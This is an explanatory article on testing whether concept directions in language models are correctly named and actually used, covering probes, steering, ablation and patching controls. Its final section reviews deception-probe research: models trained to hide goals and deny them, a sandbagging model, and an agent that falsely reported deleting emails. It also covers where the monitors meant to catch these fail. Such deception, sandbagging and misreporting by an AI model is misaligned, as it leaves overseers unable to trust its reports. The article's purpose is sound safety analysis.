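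The remedy is to collect the missing combinations. For truth and familiarity, these are familiar falsehoods, such as common misconceptions, and obscure truths. Suppose a direction gives these average scores:

| | Familiar | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | −1 |
| False | 1 | −2 |

Truth raises the score by 1 in both columns, while familiarity raises it by 3 in both rows, so "familiarity" would be the better name for the direction. If the original data contained only familiar truths and obscure falsehoods, the direction would have appeared to separate true from false by 4.

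Negation is another way to separate truth from properties that correlate with it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

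An AUROC near 0 on the negated statements means that the direction still tracked something closely, whereas 0.5 would have meant that it carried no information about them. It may have been tracking whether the city is in the named country, which makes an ordinary statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe did generalise to negation. A direction's name may therefore be right at one layer and wrong at another, even when accuracy on the original data is the same at both.

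Ying and colleagues separated truth from what the user expects. They put statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", so that a true statement went against the request and counted as a lie. They also collected cases in which Llama-3.3-70B abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. Probes trained on ordinary truths transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these two kinds of lying. A probe trained on the statements with the dishonesty instruction scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, which is closer to the 0 expected if it had learned factual truth with the sign reversed than to the 1 expected if it had learned the user's expectations.

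A common direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly between data sets. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues then removed that direction, trained another probe, and repeated this until they had five perpendicular directions that all classified well across domains. These may not be five separate notions of truth, because removing a direction found by logistic regression usually leaves a difference between the class averages, as it did for gender in BERT.

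### Concept vectors that point at something else

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately built misaligned directions. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary classifier on photographs with and without horses. They then collected 50 photographs without horses that this classifier had wrongly labelled as containing one, and trained a second classifier to tell them from other photographs without horses. Although it was trained without any photographs of horses, the second classifier still recognised them in test photographs. Over all 148 objects, classifiers trained the second way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two directions for each object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

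Some of that similarity comes from the procedure, because the photographs that trained the second direction were selected using the first. A photograph wrongly accepted as showing a horse might also show a cow, which shares real features with horses. The 0.62 therefore doesn't measure how much of the direction is background. Still, the 74% shows that a classifier can score well on a concept that is absent from its training photographs.

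The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of methods. One alternative used outlines of the objects to train directions that respond where the object is. These directions were less accurate than the logistic ones on ordinary photographs (63% against 83%) but more accurate when the backgrounds were random (59% against 55%). A researcher who chose by ordinary accuracy would have picked the directions that relied more on the background.

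Controlling the examples very tightly can also change the concept that the direction captures. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues made pairs of programs that differed only in a single inserted bug. On the benchmark BigCodeBench, the difference of means identified the correct program in 83.3% of new pairs. It picked the correct program from four independently written candidates 19.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A direction fitted to the models' own failed attempts reached 56.7%.

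Part of the shortfall came from the choice of layer, since choosing it on the benchmark itself raised the result from 19.6% to 32.9%. The loss was much smaller on a second benchmark, HumanEval, at 47.6% against 52.8%. Still, a direction that detects a small edit to a correct program is not necessarily a direction for correctness, because the matched pairs removed most of the ways a program can be wrong along with differences in style. Matched pairs are good for ruling out a confound, but the direction also needs to be tested on examples like those it will be used on.

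### Writing down rival names

The results above suggest first fitting the direction with at least two estimators, such as the difference of means and a logistic probe, and on separate halves of the data. For each pair of directions, the researcher reports the cosine and the score correlation, along with the values of both under shuffled labels. They then list other names that would fit the training labels and choose data on which the scores should differ depending on which name is right. They have to make this list before seeing the results, because afterwards they could find a plausible name for almost any pattern of scores.

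The predictions for a direction fitted to simple true and false statements might look like this. Each entry is the AUROC for ranking true statements above false ones.

| Proposed name | Negated statements | Obscure truths and common misconceptions | Ordinary statements after an instruction to be dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names that often occur together | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What the user expects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
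| Length, with lengths matched | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Real results usually fall between these values. An AUROC of 0.7 on negated statements could mean that the direction mixes truth with association, or the model doesn't know some of the facts. The score on affirmative versions of the same facts helps tell the two explanations apart.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki tested their reading of one axis in a similar spirit. It was the contrast between technical and emotional words in the pleasantness ratings, which they took to be specific to those ratings. They set out four rival accounts:

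1. Any rating would produce the same axis. They fitted two other ratings of the same words and compared the 20 most extreme words at each end. In English and Polish, the lists had few or no words in common. In Spanish, one end overlapped considerably.
2. The method finds readable axes in noise. They replaced the word vectors with random numbers, and the extreme words no longer made sense together.
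3. PCA would find the axis without any ratings. None of the first three principal components had closely matching words.
4. The axes for the three ratings are not really distinct. They partly conceded this, because the axes are not perpendicular.

These tests support the claim that the axis depends on the ratings, but they give weaker support for its name. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki rejected the first and third accounts because the word lists were far from identical, which is an easy standard to meet. None of the four accounts covers the possibility that the same contrast has a different meaning, such as concrete against abstract words or common against rare ones. Testing these alternatives would require concreteness ratings, word-frequency counts, and a set of words in which technical vocabulary is no more concrete or rare than emotional vocabulary.

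## Testing whether the model uses the direction

The statistical checks use only activations and labels, so they can't show whether a model relies on a direction. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy made this problem widely known in 2021 with an experiment in which probes recovered properties that a network didn't need for its task. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* that the experiment covered only verb tense, subject number and object number, in types of networks that predate transformers.

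In the same year, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues published *Amnesic Probing*, which tests whether a model uses a property by deleting information about it. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's direction from BERT's activations, and repeated both steps until linear probes could no longer recover the property. They then compared how much this reduced BERT's ability to predict words with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing the property hurt BERT's word predictions.

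### Ablation, patching and steering

Let x be an activation, x̄ the average activation and w a concept direction of length one. Each of the three standard interventions replaces x with an activation x′, and the model then computes its later layers from x′ as usual.

- **Ablation** sets every example's score to the average: x′ = x − (w·(x − x̄)) w
- **Patching** gives the example the score of another input, whose activation is s: x′ = x + (w·s − w·x) w
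- **Steering** adds the same amount to every example: x′ = x + αw

In the two-neuron example, the true statement has activation (5, 3), its false partner has (1, 3), and the difference-of-means direction is (1, 0). Ablation changes the true statement's activation to (0, 3). Patching in the false partner's score gives (1, 3), the false partner's activation. Steering with α = −4 gives the same result, but it would also move the false statement to (−3, 3).

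Patching works less well with the LDA direction, (0.78, −0.62). The result is (2.56, 4.95), which gives the second neuron a higher value than any of the eight statements has. Moving an activation along this direction also changes the second neuron, which truth doesn't affect. The solution is to measure the score along w and make the change along the pattern a, scaled so that w·a = 1:

x′ = x + (w·s − w·x) a

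This gives (1, 3) again. LEACE uses the same combination for ablation.

### Controls

Any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output, so an intervention needs a comparison.

The researcher can compare the concept direction's effect with the effects of **random directions of equal size**. For steering, the researcher draws random directions of length one and uses the same α. For ablation, removing a random direction is too weak a control. With 4,096 neurons, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of the variance, or 0.02%, so removing it hardly changes anything. A fairer control subtracts the same amount from each example as the real ablation did, but along the random direction. The permutation formula then gives a p-value.

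**Directions fitted to shuffled labels** are usually a stricter control than random directions, because PLS favours high-variance directions even when the labels are random. The first PLS component fitted to shuffled labels accounts for about 1/d_eff of the variance, where d_eff is the effective dimension. If d_eff is 20, that is 5%, about 200 times the share of a random direction. If ablating the concept direction does no more damage than ablating these directions, the damage may be unrelated to the concept.

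**Unrelated outputs.** Intervening on a birth-year direction should not change the model's answer about a mountain's height or make its grammar worse. The researcher should choose these unrelated outputs before intervening, and include some of the same type as the target, such as other numbers.

To measure a **dose-response curve**, the researcher varies the strength of the intervention from negative to positive and checks that the output changes gradually and with the right sign. The range of scores on real inputs shows which strengths are realistic.

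Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* why testing a direction at a single steering strength isn't enough. In the language model Qwen3-1.7B, they studied a sparse-autoencoder feature that was most active in text where an AI disclaims having feelings or opinions. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the feature's direction should have raised this share, but at a coefficient of +500 the model instead took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At +1,000, the disclaimers disappeared. These changes were large relative to the average activation on the prompts, which had a length of about 1,577.

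They also found that changes in random directions, when as large as their strongest interventions, reduced the model's variety of words by a third. The usual checks for broken output detect repeated loops and abnormal length, but they missed some conditions in which variety had fallen to a third of normal. A dose-response curve should therefore include a measure of text quality that can detect such damage.

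### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

The birth-year study by Heinzerling and Inui is the fullest example of this kind of test for PLS. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, seven PLS components predicted the model's answers with an R² of 0.91. When they shuffled the labels or replaced the activations with random ones, PLS found no predictive components.

These controls also show that the R² of 0.91 was measured on held-out people. On random activations of this shape, a single PLS component has an in-sample R² of about 0.84, so the controls would not have failed if the fit had been measured in-sample. The R² also peaked at seven components, whereas an in-sample R² never falls as components are added. The 0.91 is therefore good evidence that the answers are decodable, although picking the best number of components may have inflated it by at most a little.

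They then intervened on 100 people who were not used in the fit. They added multiples of one component at a time, covering the range found in the training data in 80 steps. By the definitions above this is steering, though they call it patching. They changed five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once, partly because later layers can compensate for a change at a single layer.

The model gave the following answers for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. The strength is a fraction of the largest change, and the rank correlation is between strength and answer.

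| Component | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength +0.5 | Strength +1 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1815 | 1902 | 1932 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1940 | 1955 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1902 | 1902 | 1935 | 1980 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1858 | 1902 | 1958 | 1980 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1880 | 1902 | 1964 | 2012 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1906 | 1902 | 1929 | 1929 | 0.39 |

The fifth component had the most consistent effect, and the first came third. The PLS fit doesn't use the later layers, so a component's order in the fit doesn't determine how strongly the model responds to it. This is one person's table, but it shows that the first component doesn't always have the most consistent effect.

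Rank correlation also obscures where an edit has no effect, where its effect reverses, and how large the effect is. The second component had a rank correlation of 0.87, although pushing it in the negative direction never changed the answer. With the first component, the answer dropped to 1619 at intermediate negative strengths and then rose again to 1815. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the answers moved in the right direction, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but they went from 12,000 to an absurd 7.5 billion.

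A good fit did not guarantee a consistent effect across properties either:

| Property | R² of the PLS fit | Average rank correlation after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Elevation was the hardest property to predict, yet steering changed it most consistently. One explanation is that some of these directions represent "larger number" rather than a specific property. In support of this, steering also changed properties it wasn't targeting. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for targeted properties and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53, so its directions were barely specific to their properties. Some side effects might be appropriate. For example, steering along the birth-year direction also changed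 the model's answers about death years, with a rank correlation of 0.68, and people born later usually die later.

Heinzerling and Inui did not steer along random directions for comparison. Any strong push that gradually shifts the answer one way will produce a high rank correlation, positive or negative, so a few high values could occur by chance. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), a follow-up on how models compare two entities, included this control. It measured how often an intervention on one of the entities flipped the model's answer, and compared PLS directions with random ones at each layer. The difference between the two narrowed for latitude, so the paper suggests that the direction may not matter for that property. The PLS fit was above 0.8 for every property, including latitude, so the fit alone would not have revealed this problem.

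### When prediction and use come apart

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features a probe's score depends on and which ones the model's most likely next token depends on. They built a graph for each by following contributions backwards through the features of a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but approximates a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. They then removed features found only in the probe's graph, only in the next token's graph, or in both.

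The table gives the change in the probe's score, followed by the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

| Features removed | Toxicity, Gemma | Truthfulness, Gemma | Toxicity, Llama | Truthfulness, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 102.5 | 41.9 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Probe only | −61.2; 0% | −12.0; 25% | −0.53; 0% | about 0; 0% |
| Output only | −0.7; 100% | −0.03; 100% | about 0; 100% | −0.02; 100% |
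| Both graphs | −66.0; 38% | −38.9; 67% | +0.24; 78% | −0.03; 17% |

For toxicity, the separation is clear in both models. Removing the probe-only features lowered Gemma's toxicity score by 60% without changing any next tokens. Removing the output-only features changed the token every time but barely affected the score. The separation is less clear for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens. In Llama, removing them didn't lower the probe's score, so the Llama result can't show a separation.

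Palit and colleagues conclude that models represent concepts and generate output through separate mechanisms. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the procedure builds in some of the separation. The probe-only features are by definition those that the tracing method found unimportant for the next token. The shared features are more informative. Removing them from Gemma lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed 38% of the tokens, so some of what the probe reads seems to affect the output. However, no condition removed an equal number of randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much of the 38% comes from general damage to the model.

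The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. After reading a toxic quotation in a harassment report, a model may predict "removed" as the next word whether or not it has detected the toxicity, and the difference may only show in its output two sentences later. Testing whether a model uses information about toxicity requires an output that should depend on it, such as whether the model continues an abusive message when asked.

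Agarwal and colleagues trained probes to recover sentences' grammatical structure from the activations of 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differed in one detail. For example, "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" was paired with the same sentence ending in "donates". If the probes measured the knowledge that models use for this task, models with better probe scores should have done better on it.

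None of the three kinds of probe significantly predicted models' overall accuracy, and the best one explained about 5% of the variation between models after adjustment. Among individual grammatical phenomena, the only significant relation was for agreement between pronouns and the words they refer to. That result is doubtful because a control probe, trained on similarity of word meaning, significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. For most models, in three of four difficult sentence types, whether the probe found the relevant grammatical link agreed with whether the model chose the right sentence only 40–60% of the time.

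With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and the best probe's correlation was about 0.28, so the study can't rule out a moderate relation. It also didn't intervene on the models, so it doesn't show that they don't use the structure the probes recover. All 32 models might use it equally but differ in how easily a linear probe can decode it. The result does show that a high probe score can't replace a test of behaviour.

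A concept's importance can also change during training while a probe's score stays the same. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive the model's next-token error is to small changes inside a probe's subspace. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, and g is the gradient of the error with respect to the activation, the share of the sensitivity inside the subspace is

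π = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

For a random subspace with k of the d dimensions, π would average k/d. They compared π with this baseline, then subtracted the result of the same comparison for a control task that gave words random labels. In two Pythia models, probe scores usually rose throughout training. For several concepts, including part of speech, sensitivity peaked within about the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps and then fell, though it stayed above the control.

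This measure considers only tiny changes around real activations, so it avoids unrealistic ones but can miss directions the model uses. If the model already gives its answer a probability close to 1, a tiny change along an important direction barely affects the error, even though a large one would change the answer.

### Patching can open a dormant pathway

An intervention can change the output exactly as expected and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* with a tiny network that simply copies its input. For an input x, its three neurons have the activations

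h = (x, 0, x)

and its output is

2h₂ + h₃ = x

The third neuron equals x and alone determines the output. The first also equals x, but it has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero, so its pathway is dormant.

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third neuron. Its score is x/√2, so it predicts the input perfectly. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the score from a run on 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network gives for an input of 5, even though the network doesn't normally use this direction to compute its output. The score gets its information about x from the first neuron, but patching it also changes the second neuron, which normally carries no information about x.

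Ablation doesn't reveal the problem. If inputs average zero, ablating the direction changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops from 1 to 0, just as it would if the network relied on the direction. Two other checks do reveal it. First, the patch gives the second neuron a value of 2, which it never has on a real input. Second, if we replace the first two neurons' values with those from the other run, the activations become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. It is a warning sign when patching one direction within a set of neurons has more effect than replacing the whole set.

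Makelov and colleagues reported similar behaviour in the language model GPT-2 small. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the technical definition of the illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the cases in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. A strict definition is hard to apply partly because a concept often shifts neurons that later layers ignore. In the toy network, the activations for two inputs differ along (1, 0, 1), which includes the unread first neuron. Patching along this direction is still correct, because it exactly reproduces the other input's activations.

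The risk depends on how the researcher found the direction. The first PLS component and the difference of means give a dormant neuron almost zero weight, because its activation hardly varies with the labels. LDA and CCA can give a large weight to a neuron that barely varies, if its small variation correlates with the concept. The risk is greatest for directions optimised to change the output, since the optimisation will use any dormant pathway it finds.

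### Redundancy can hide real use

A model may use a direction even if ablating it doesn't change the model's answers. Suppose two neurons each hold +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a later layer answers "true" when their sum is positive. Setting either neuron to zero changes no answers, because the other still gives the sum the right sign. Setting both to zero makes the sum zero for every statement, so the layer can no longer tell true statements from false ones.

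Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that Qwen3-1.7B could still do ordinary tasks, such as writing a soup recipe, when they suppressed any one of three features. When they suppressed all three at the same coefficient, the model wrote recipes with the right sentence structure but with placeholders instead of ingredients. The combined change is nearly twice as large as a single one, so they also tested changes of matching size in random directions. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features suppressed, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

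Size alone therefore doesn't explain the damage. However, the experiment suppressed the features by subtracting a fixed amount, which can push a feature far below its normal range. Damage from setting each feature to its average value instead would have been better evidence that the model normally needs at least one of the three.

Removing a direction fitted by a probe may often leave much of the information about the concept in place. For example, removing the logistic regression direction for gender from BERT barely lowered a new probe's accuracy. If a model's behaviour doesn't change after such an ablation, that is probably because most of the information is still there. Before interpreting a lack of effect, a researcher should measure how well a new probe can still predict the concept, and use a method such as LEACE that removes it more completely. Even then, the model may recover the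 concept from another token or recompute it in a later layer, so the ablation may need to cover several layers and tokens.

### Removal can damage other information

Stronger removal can also remove features unrelated to the concept, because the probe that guides it may use them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use such features even when the concept's own features allow perfect classification. Their proof covers probes that leave the widest gap between classes. If another feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary, the probe can widen the gap by giving that feature some weight.

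Suppose the activations have two coordinates, profession and gender, and the model assigns professions using only the sign of the first. Because the two are correlated in the training data, the gender probe finds the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing it changes the profession coordinate p to

p′ = 0.64p − 0.48g

where g is the gender coordinate. For two people with p = 1 and gender coordinates of 2 and −2, the new values are −0.32 and 1.6. The model now gets the first person's profession wrong, and its answer depends on gender for the first time.

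A researcher using amnesic probing would interpret the loss of accuracy as evidence that the model had relied on gender. Kumar and colleagues show that further rounds of removal can't undo the damage and may eventually erase everything in the activation. LEACE also removes information about profession if one gender is more common in some professions, because the difference of means then includes a profession component. Balancing the examples helps, as does checking whether the researcher can still decode unrelated concepts after the removal.

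### Flexible maps can make almost any network fit

Some researchers learn the intervention by training a map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate between two inputs, convert the result back to activations and check whether the output changes as it would under a proposed algorithm. If the map is a rotation, this is equivalent to patching along learned directions.

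In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights, which can't work out who receives an object in a sentence. With a flexible enough map, swapping coordinates still gave the predicted output 100% of the time, because the map itself had learned to do the task.

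This problem affects PLS and the difference of means much less, because they are linear and are fitted without using the effect of the intervention. If a researcher optimises a direction or map for its effect on the output, the test needs new prompts and a comparison with a map trained in the same way on an untrained network.

### Which results support "used" and "not used"

The interventions are most informative in combination, because each can fail in a different way.

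| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Patching shifts the relevant output by roughly the expected amount in both directions, ablation impairs it, and control directions and unrelated outputs change much less | The model uses the direction at that layer for that task |
| Strong steering changes the output, but patching with scores from real inputs does not | The direction can control the output, but the model may not normally use it |
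| Ablation changes nothing, but a new probe can still recover the concept | Undecided, because of redundancy |
| Ablation harms related and unrelated outputs alike | Undecided, because of general damage |
| Ablation removes all decodable information about the concept and changes nothing, although replacing the whole activation does change the output | The model does not use the concept at that layer for that task |

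Showing that the model uses a direction also requires ruling out a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use. This means checking that the patched activations resemble real ones and that patching the direction has no more effect than replacing the whole activation. In the birth-year study, the effects on held-out people are evidence that the model uses the direction, and the intervention strengths stayed within the range of the training data. But the study had no ablation or control directions, and the side effects were large, so the evidence is stronger that the direction raises numbers than that it is specific to birth years.

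Showing that the model doesn't use a direction is harder than showing that it does. The researcher also needs to test replacing the whole activation. If even that has no effect, the chosen layer or token may not matter for the task. Probes for leftover information should include nonlinear ones, since later layers are nonlinear too. The number of prompts also limits the claim. If an ablation changes none of 100 answers, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 3%, which may be too high for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

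## Checking safety claims about what a model represents

Safety researchers look for concepts such as deception using the methods that Heinzerling and Inui applied to birth years. Birth years are easy to collect, and researchers can use the model's own answers as labels, but deceptive replies are rare and someone has to decide which replies count as deceptive. Published studies usually include only some of the checks, which limits the claims they can support.

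### A direction for asking questions

*From Behavior to Mechanism* compared how six language models respond to requests that mildly conflict with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave a substantive answer to 58 of 100 such requests and asked for clarification on the other 42. To test whether Llama's activations predict which response it will give, the study recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before Llama had written anything, at every fourth of the model's 80 layers (d = 8,192, n = 100).

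| Check | What the study did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | Nested cross-validation, with a balanced accuracy of 0.83–0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76 | Keeping similar requests in one fold |
| Shuffled labels | 200 reruns of the whole procedure at each layer | A correction for testing 20 layers |
| Untrained networks and the input | A probe on a much smaller model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 | Random weights and word counts |
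| Important neurons | Nothing | Nothing it needed, since it makes no claim about neurons |
| Other directions and names | Directions fitted to two halves of the data, and a second estimator | A shuffled-label baseline for how well the halves agree |
| Interventions | Steering and ablation on held-out prompts | Control directions for steering, and a control that removes as much as the ablation |

### What 200 shuffles can show

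With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or 0.00498. The study reports p ≈ 0.005 for every layer from 16 upwards, so all 16 of these layers have the lowest value they could have. Since the study tested 20 layers, the simplest correction multiplies each p-value by 20:

20 × 1/201 = 0.0995

No layer could pass at the 5% level after this correction, however accurate its probe. A layer would need p ≤ 0.05/20 = 1/400 to pass, which requires at least 399 shuffles per layer.

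The evidence is still strong. Guessing on classes of 42 and 58 prompts gives a balanced accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the best of 20 independent layers would average about 0.59 by chance. The best real layer reached 0.866. If the test used the maximum over layers as its statistic, the smallest possible p-value for the whole set would still be 1/201, with no extra shuffles. All 16 layers would also remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The study used this procedure for its 330 behavioural comparisons but doesn't mention applying it to the layers.

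When the data can be shuffled in only a few distinct ways, running more shuffles can't lower the smallest possible p-value. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, fitted directions for six moral concepts and tested whether they form the two groups of three that a psychological theory predicts. There are only ten ways to split six concepts into two groups of three, so p can't fall below 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson notes this limit and calls the test underpowered.

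### What the clarification probe reads

All 100 prompts involve a conflict of values, so the direction can't represent value conflict. It separates the prompts where Llama asks a question from those it answers, and a direction that represents how vague a prompt is would fit the same labels.

The small-model comparison addresses this possibility. Llama-3.2-1B hadn't written any of the responses, but a probe on its activations predicted the larger model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. The study argues that vagueness alone doesn't explain the larger model's 14-point advantage, but acknowledges that the larger model may pick up more detail from the same prompt. With 100 prompts, the two accuracies have standard errors of roughly 3 and 5 points, and the study doesn't test whether the difference is statistically significant.

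A better comparison would be a large model that rarely asks for clarification, such as DeepSeek-R1, which did so on at most 4 of the same 100 prompts. If DeepSeek-R1's activations predicted equally well whether Llama would ask for clarification, the probe would probably be detecting a property of the prompt rather than Llama's upcoming response.

Next, the study fitted a difference of means at layer 40 to half the prompts and steered Llama's answers to the other half:

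| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama asks for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The median activation at this layer has a length of 12.1, so the strongest pushes were about as long as the activation. The weaker pushes are more informative, and a strength of −3 was enough to cut the rate from 40% to 16%. The answers stayed fluent even under the strongest pushes. However, the study didn't steer along any other direction for comparison.

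Ablating the direction at all 80 layers reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50. With the two halves exchanged, the number fell from 23 to 5. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 questions in the first test and 23 in the second. The study describes the random direction as having equal norm, but this only means that both directions had length one. Removing a random direction changes the activations much less than removing the direction being tested. The ablation also set scores to zero instead of to their average, which may have pushed every activation the same way, as steering does.

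The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the random control. Directions fitted to shuffled labels would have been a fairer baseline, but 0.82 is high enough that the conclusion would probably stand. A second estimator, with a ridge penalty, classified about as well on average, but its directions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29. The prompts therefore don't determine a single best direction for prediction.

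The study concludes that the direction "both predicts the behavior before generation and controls it". The claim about prediction is well supported for Llama on prompts like these. The steering results also support the claim that the direction can control the behaviour. Llama probably uses the direction in its ordinary computation too, but showing this would require a control that removes an equal amount from each activation. The study probed only Llama, so it can't explain why the six models behave differently.

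### Deception probes on new models and new lies

Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They paired honest and deceptive instructions with simple factual statements and fitted a probe to the activations at one layer. They scored each reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, they reported catching at least 96% of deceptive ones.

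*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated the method and found a discrepancy in the released code, which set that threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores instead of average scores for whole replies. Correcting this reduced detection on a role-playing data set from 96% to 73.2%, which implies that the original threshold flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

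| Test | Caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, original threshold | 96% | 1% intended | – |
| Role-playing, corrected threshold | 73.2% | 1% | – |
| Model denying a hidden goal to business customers | 94% | 2% | 0.997 |
| Same model denying it to free users | 2% | 2% | 0.75 |
| Agents' false reports, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% per turn | 0.979 |
| Agents' false reports, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% per turn | 0.979 |

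Cooney and colleagues also tested the method on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender. The median balanced accuracy was 0.85 when they told the original models to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest replies, but the threshold no longer separated the two.

The probe's balanced accuracy was also about 0.5 when the researchers gave an untrained model the gender secret in its instructions, so training wasn't the only cause of this drop. A probe fitted to the model's answer to "did you lie?" did better, with 0.85 on the instructed version of the gender secret and a median of 0.65 on the trained models.

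*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a similar gap between instructed and spontaneous deception in two Llama models. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 when an added instruction prompted the deception, but only 0.53 to 0.72 without one. A probe that works only on instructed lies may be detecting the instruction.

The strongest positive results come from a much larger training set. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts and tested them on agents secretly pursuing a second task. In the model Qwen3.5-397B, their best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful steps flagged by one of the probes was 25 to 28 percentage points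 higher than the share flagged by a monitor based on the model Kimi K3.

These figures call for caution because the agents were following instructions to pursue the second task, so their deception was not spontaneous. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test data, which fixed the false-alarm rate at 1%. The rate could be higher on new work.

They also trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider to business customers and deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials, but only 2% when the model denied the same goal to free users. The researchers suggest that the model's persona with free users may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case the denial isn't a lie. The low rate could also mean that the probe failed to detect real lies.

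If researchers can explain every miss this way, no result could count against the probe, so the explanation needs independent evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues provided such evidence for a different model, one trained to underperform at maths. The probe's AUROC on the model's denials was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

The probes added little to what the models' own answers revealed. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.908 for one type of probe and 0.913 for a baseline that compared the models' probabilities of admitting and denying a lie.

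In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied deception by agents that had not been told to deceive. They gave the agents everyday tasks, such as deleting emails or returning a purchase, and added pressures such as a failing tool or a notice from a superior. One agent used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

Their probe for false reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 7 of 37 cases at the stricter threshold. Both can be true because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor has to use a strict one. If every deceptive run scored higher than 98% of honest runs but lower than the other 2%, the AUROC would be 0.98, yet a threshold that flags 1% of honest runs would catch none of the deceptive ones.

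The false-alarm rates are also per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of honest runs. The real figure is probably lower, because turns in the same run resemble one another.

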